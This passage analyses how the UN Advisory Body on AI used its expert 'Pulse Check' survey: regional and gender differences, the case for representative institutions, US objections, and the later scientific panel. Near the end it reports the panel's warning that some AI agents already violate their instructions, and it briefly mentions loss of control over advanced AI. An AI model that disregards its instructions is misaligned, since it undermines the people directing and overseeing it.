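Residence could instead hide part of a regional difference. Fifty-three respondents lived on the other side of the WEOG divide from their country of nationality. If they all answered like the people around them, comparing respondents by residence would raise the gap on inaccurate information from 0.35 to about 0.5. People who move abroad probably share some views with both places, so the gap would likely rise by less.

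Recruitment is the hardest factor to separate from region, because OSET relied more on referrals and regional networks in some regions than in others. For example, if a network of peace and security researchers supplied many of the African respondents, that could help explain why African respondents rated armed conflict so highly. Annex E does not report how many people came through each route. Researchers could not adjust for recruitment without a record of who referred whom, even if they had the unpublished individual answers.

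## How the final report used the results

The Advisory Body used the Pulse Check mainly to argue that the institutions governing AI should include people from every region. It also cited the survey to show that AI risks are urgent, that policy should start from who could be harmed, and that institutions must adapt faster. It had already expressed most of these views in its interim report. Its only proposal for continuing the survey was an annual poll of experts, which the UN does not appear to have adopted.

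### From concern to urgency

In paragraphs 21 to 24 of the final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI summarised the concern ratings and concluded that they highlighted "a sense of urgency among experts to address risks". The ratings show that most respondents feared AI would soon do more harm. But Annex E describes no questions about what governments should do about it, or how fast. A respondent could be very concerned about disinformation and still think that new rules would achieve little, or that existing regulators could deal with it.

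To conclude from worry about AI that action is urgent, one must also assume that acting now would work better than acting later. The Advisory Body defended this assumption in paragraph 206, near the end of the report, without using the survey. It argued that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, their response might come too late.

Some of the survey's findings also changed slightly in the final report. Some of the most worried respondents had named agentic systems among the trends that could most affect AI risks. In paragraph 33, this became a statement that some experts expected agentic systems to be deployed in 2025. But a respondent could think a trend might matter a great deal without predicting when it would arrive.

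### Starting from who could be harmed

Paragraphs 26 to 30 of the report set out the vulnerability-based approach, in which policymakers ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable, rather than listing dangers such as "risk to safety". Box 4 sorts AI risks this way under these headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

The Advisory Body used children as its example, which came from its expert discussions rather than the survey. A list of technical failures might put privacy breaches, addictive design and content in the wrong language under separate headings. Policymakers who start from children see these problems together, and may decide to require a child impact assessment before a school or company uses an AI system.

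The survey contributed answers to a free-text question asking respondents to name individuals, groups or systems that AI might harm. These answers appear as a word cloud in Figure 3. The Advisory Body noted that the answers varied, and that the policy agendas they imply would vary too. This is fair, but it only weakly supports planning policy around who or what is vulnerable, because the question asked respondents to think in those terms. One could compare this approach with another by asking some experts to plan policy from a list of vulnerable groups and others from a list of technical failures, then checking which plans missed more.

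The ratings cannot confirm the approach either, because OSET loosely based its list of 14 areas on the categories in Box 4. Six areas, such as malicious use by non-State actors, are defined mainly by who uses the AI or how it goes wrong.

The approach is most useful when a harm falls on some people much more than others. It gives less guidance on dangers that affect everyone, such as loss of control over advanced AI, which Box 4 does not list.

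### Faster change and slow institutions

The Advisory Body cited the forecasts of acceleration in paragraph 32, where it argued that the race to develop and deploy AI defies traditional regulation. It then warned that accountability may not keep up as organisations automate more decisions, and called for "agile governance".

The survey supports only the first step of this argument, that change will speed up. It included no questions about how quickly institutions adapt. The argument may hold without acceleration. If a law takes three years to pass and companies release major models every few months, the law will lag behind even at a constant pace of change.

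The forecast about adoption is probably more relevant here than the one about technical change. A health regulator, for example, has little to do about a new model until hospitals start using it.

### The argument for global representation

In paragraphs 24 and 30, the Advisory Body used the differences between groups to support its first two recommendations, an international scientific panel on AI and a policy dialogue among governments. The argument can be set out as follows:

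1. Experts from different groups see the risks of AI differently.
2. If some groups have no part in setting the agenda, it will miss their concerns.
3. Therefore, the panel and the dialogue must be globally representative.

The first premise is well supported for men and women, but less so for regions, where most of the gaps were small. One way to judge whether the differences matter is to compare the four areas, out of 14, that each group rated highest on average, as if the dialogue had time for only four. WEOG nationals and other respondents had the same top four: information integrity, armed conflict, inequality and malicious use. Men also had these four, but women had discrimination instead of malicious use, as did African respondents by a narrow margin.

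The whole sample would also have chosen the original four. Although women made up 45% of respondents, discrimination was not among them. Including a group is therefore not enough to get its concerns onto an agenda. How the members' views are combined also matters, and the Advisory Body does not address this in its argument.

The second premise is about existing agendas. In footnote 13, the Advisory Body named topics that matter to certain regions but that major AI initiatives neglect, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalized groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. It cited the Pulse Check as evidence that WEOG respondents and others perceive risks differently.

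The survey covered only the last two of these topics. On both, the gap between WEOG and other respondents was about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The gap between African and WEOG respondents would have been better evidence, since African respondents were more concerned about both topics by more than 0.4 points, or nearly three standard errors. But even a large gap would show only that people care about a topic. Showing that the initiatives neglect it would require examining their agendas, and the footnote cites no study that does this.

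The Advisory Body had stronger evidence about which countries were absent from international AI initiatives. It looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the declarations from two AI summits, and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the African Group, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group.

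A survey can show a body what absent groups think without giving them seats, which makes the Pulse Check a slightly awkward argument for seats. But whoever writes the questionnaire also shapes the agenda. Box 4 includes technological dependency and the underuse of AI, which may matter a lot to countries that import most of their AI. Neither had its own area in the survey, so respondents could not rate them.

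One can also argue for representation without relying on a survey. The Advisory Body wrote that it would be deeply unfair to impose the effects of AI on most people without giving them a say. Even if every region had given identical ratings, few people would conclude that Africa needs no representation. The Advisory Body also argued that rules must cover the whole world to be effective, because otherwise countries may compete by lowering their standards.

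Fairness is a better reason for a representative dialogue than for a representative scientific panel, because governments use a dialogue to discuss what to do, while a panel assesses evidence. A better reason for a representative panel is that experts in different countries know different things, such as how a diagnostic tool performs on local patients. Differences in respondents' concern might reflect this sort of knowledge, but they might also reflect values or how OSET found its respondents.

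### The US government's objections

The US government drew the opposite conclusion from disagreement among experts. Before the final report came out, it commented on the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), which had suggested an expert process similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It said the IPCC had succeeded partly because climate scientists already agreed on a good deal, whereas AI researchers were deeply divided, so the findings of a similar panel on AI would "reflect the particular intuitions of the selected experts".

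The Pulse Check gives some support to this objection. If experts' views depend partly on their gender or region, whoever selects the panel influences its findings. A broad membership only reduces that influence.

In its final report, the Advisory Body proposed that the panel identify both areas of scientific consensus and areas that need more research, so the panel would not have to produce agreement where there was none.

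The US government also preferred to leave AI to existing UN agencies, because AI's risks depend on where people use it. The vulnerability-based approach could support this view, because the UN already has agencies for children, workers and refugees. The Advisory Body replied to this kind of argument in paragraph 77, saying that these agencies' specific mandates prevent any of them from dealing with AI comprehensively.

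The US also asked the Advisory Body to publish the research and data behind its recommendations. Annex E partly meets this request, but it gives only group averages and percentages.

### The proposed annual survey

The most practical idea related to the Pulse Check is the Advisory Body's suggestion, in paragraph 97(b), to poll experts around the world about risks every year. It expected the results to influence what the policy dialogue discussed. It had proposed that the dialogue meet twice a year, perhaps with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other on risks. The panel could survey experts before the meeting on risks, and governments could then discuss what worried the experts most.

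The Pulse Check relied on respondents' memory to track changes in concern. Annual surveys would also avoid this problem, because the panel could measure the change directly by asking the same questions every year, provided that it recruited people in a similar way each time.

But the idea had little formal weight, because a government could accept Recommendation 1 in full without ever running a survey. The recommendation lists an annual report, quarterly research digests and occasional reports on new issues as the panel's work, but does not mention the survey. The Advisory Body also wrote that the panel would not necessarily do its own research.

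It is also debatable whether concern should decide what governments discuss. A problem that worries nearly everyone may already get plenty of attention, and a meeting might achieve more by discussing one that few people have noticed. A survey could help identify such problems by also asking which risks are neglected.

### How much the survey changed

Most of the conclusions that the Advisory Body supported with the survey were already in its interim report, published five months before OSET sent the questionnaire. In that report, the members described a "global governance deficit", sorted risks by vulnerability, and called for horizon scanning and more participation from the global South. They also proposed an expert-led process that would report on AI's direction about every six months.

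The interim report had six categories of risk, including "groups" and "values and norms". The Advisory Body reduced these to four in the final report, but did not attribute the change to the survey. It had also planned to develop the categories into a framework for assessing risk, but the final report contains a revised list instead, and leaves a "global governance risk taxonomy" to a proposed UN office for AI.

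The executive summary of the final report doesn't mention the survey. The introduction lists it as one of several sources, along with more than 250 written submissions and 18 deep dives involving more than 500 experts. The survey seems mostly to have illustrated views that the Advisory Body's members already held. The proposal most likely to have grown out of the Pulse Check is the annual survey, since the interim report called for regular risk assessments but not for polls of experts. The final report doesn't explain where the idea came from.

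The survey could be useful even if it changed nothing, because the Advisory Body would have found it harder to write about urgency if most respondents had been unconcerned. But many respondents came from the Body's own networks, so this was a weak test.

The Advisory Body's most notable decision was not to recommend an international AI agency, and it did not cite the survey in support. Some of the people it consulted had wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body replied that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that Member States had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It said that it had focused on near-term risks and opportunities, and that governments might need to reconsider if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, for example because of the prospect of uncontrollable AI.

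### What became of the proposals

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. The compact committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI, Onmanorama (2026) reported. The final report had come out only days earlier, so the published survey results are very unlikely to have influenced the compact's text.

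In August 2025, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations credits the Advisory Body with proposing both. The Panel has 40 members, within the range of 30 to 50 that the Advisory Body had suggested. Its regional balance can be compared with that of the Pulse Check by using the country listed for each member:

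| Region | Pulse Check respondents | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| WEOG | 175 (50%) | 15 (38%) |
| Africa | 67 (19%) | 8 (20%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 (18%) | 10 (25%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 (9%) | 4 (10%) |
| Eastern Europe | 13 (4%) | 3 (8%) |

The Panel's members are less Western than the survey's respondents were, and much less American. Two of the 40 members are from the United States, compared with about a fifth of the respondents. The UN therefore largely did what the Advisory Body wanted on representation.

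The United Nations lists annual reports and thematic briefs among the Panel's outputs, but not the annual survey. The Panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) announced that governments would hear the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Neither that announcement nor the executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mentions the Pulse Check.

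The Panel's priorities also differ from the survey's ranking. The Pulse Check's respondents were least concerned about unintended actions by AI systems and interactions among them, but the Panel gave AI agents one of the eight headings in its main chapter on evidence. It warned that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, that some already violate them, and that interactions among agents may create new risks.

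That would have been a misuse of old data, since the respondents were looking only as far as November 2025. A new survey in early 2026 might well have ranked agents higher. The Panel wrote that policymakers need evidence before they act, but may have waited too long by the time it exists. Such surveys could ease this problem, because experts can report a worry before anyone has the data to confirm it.
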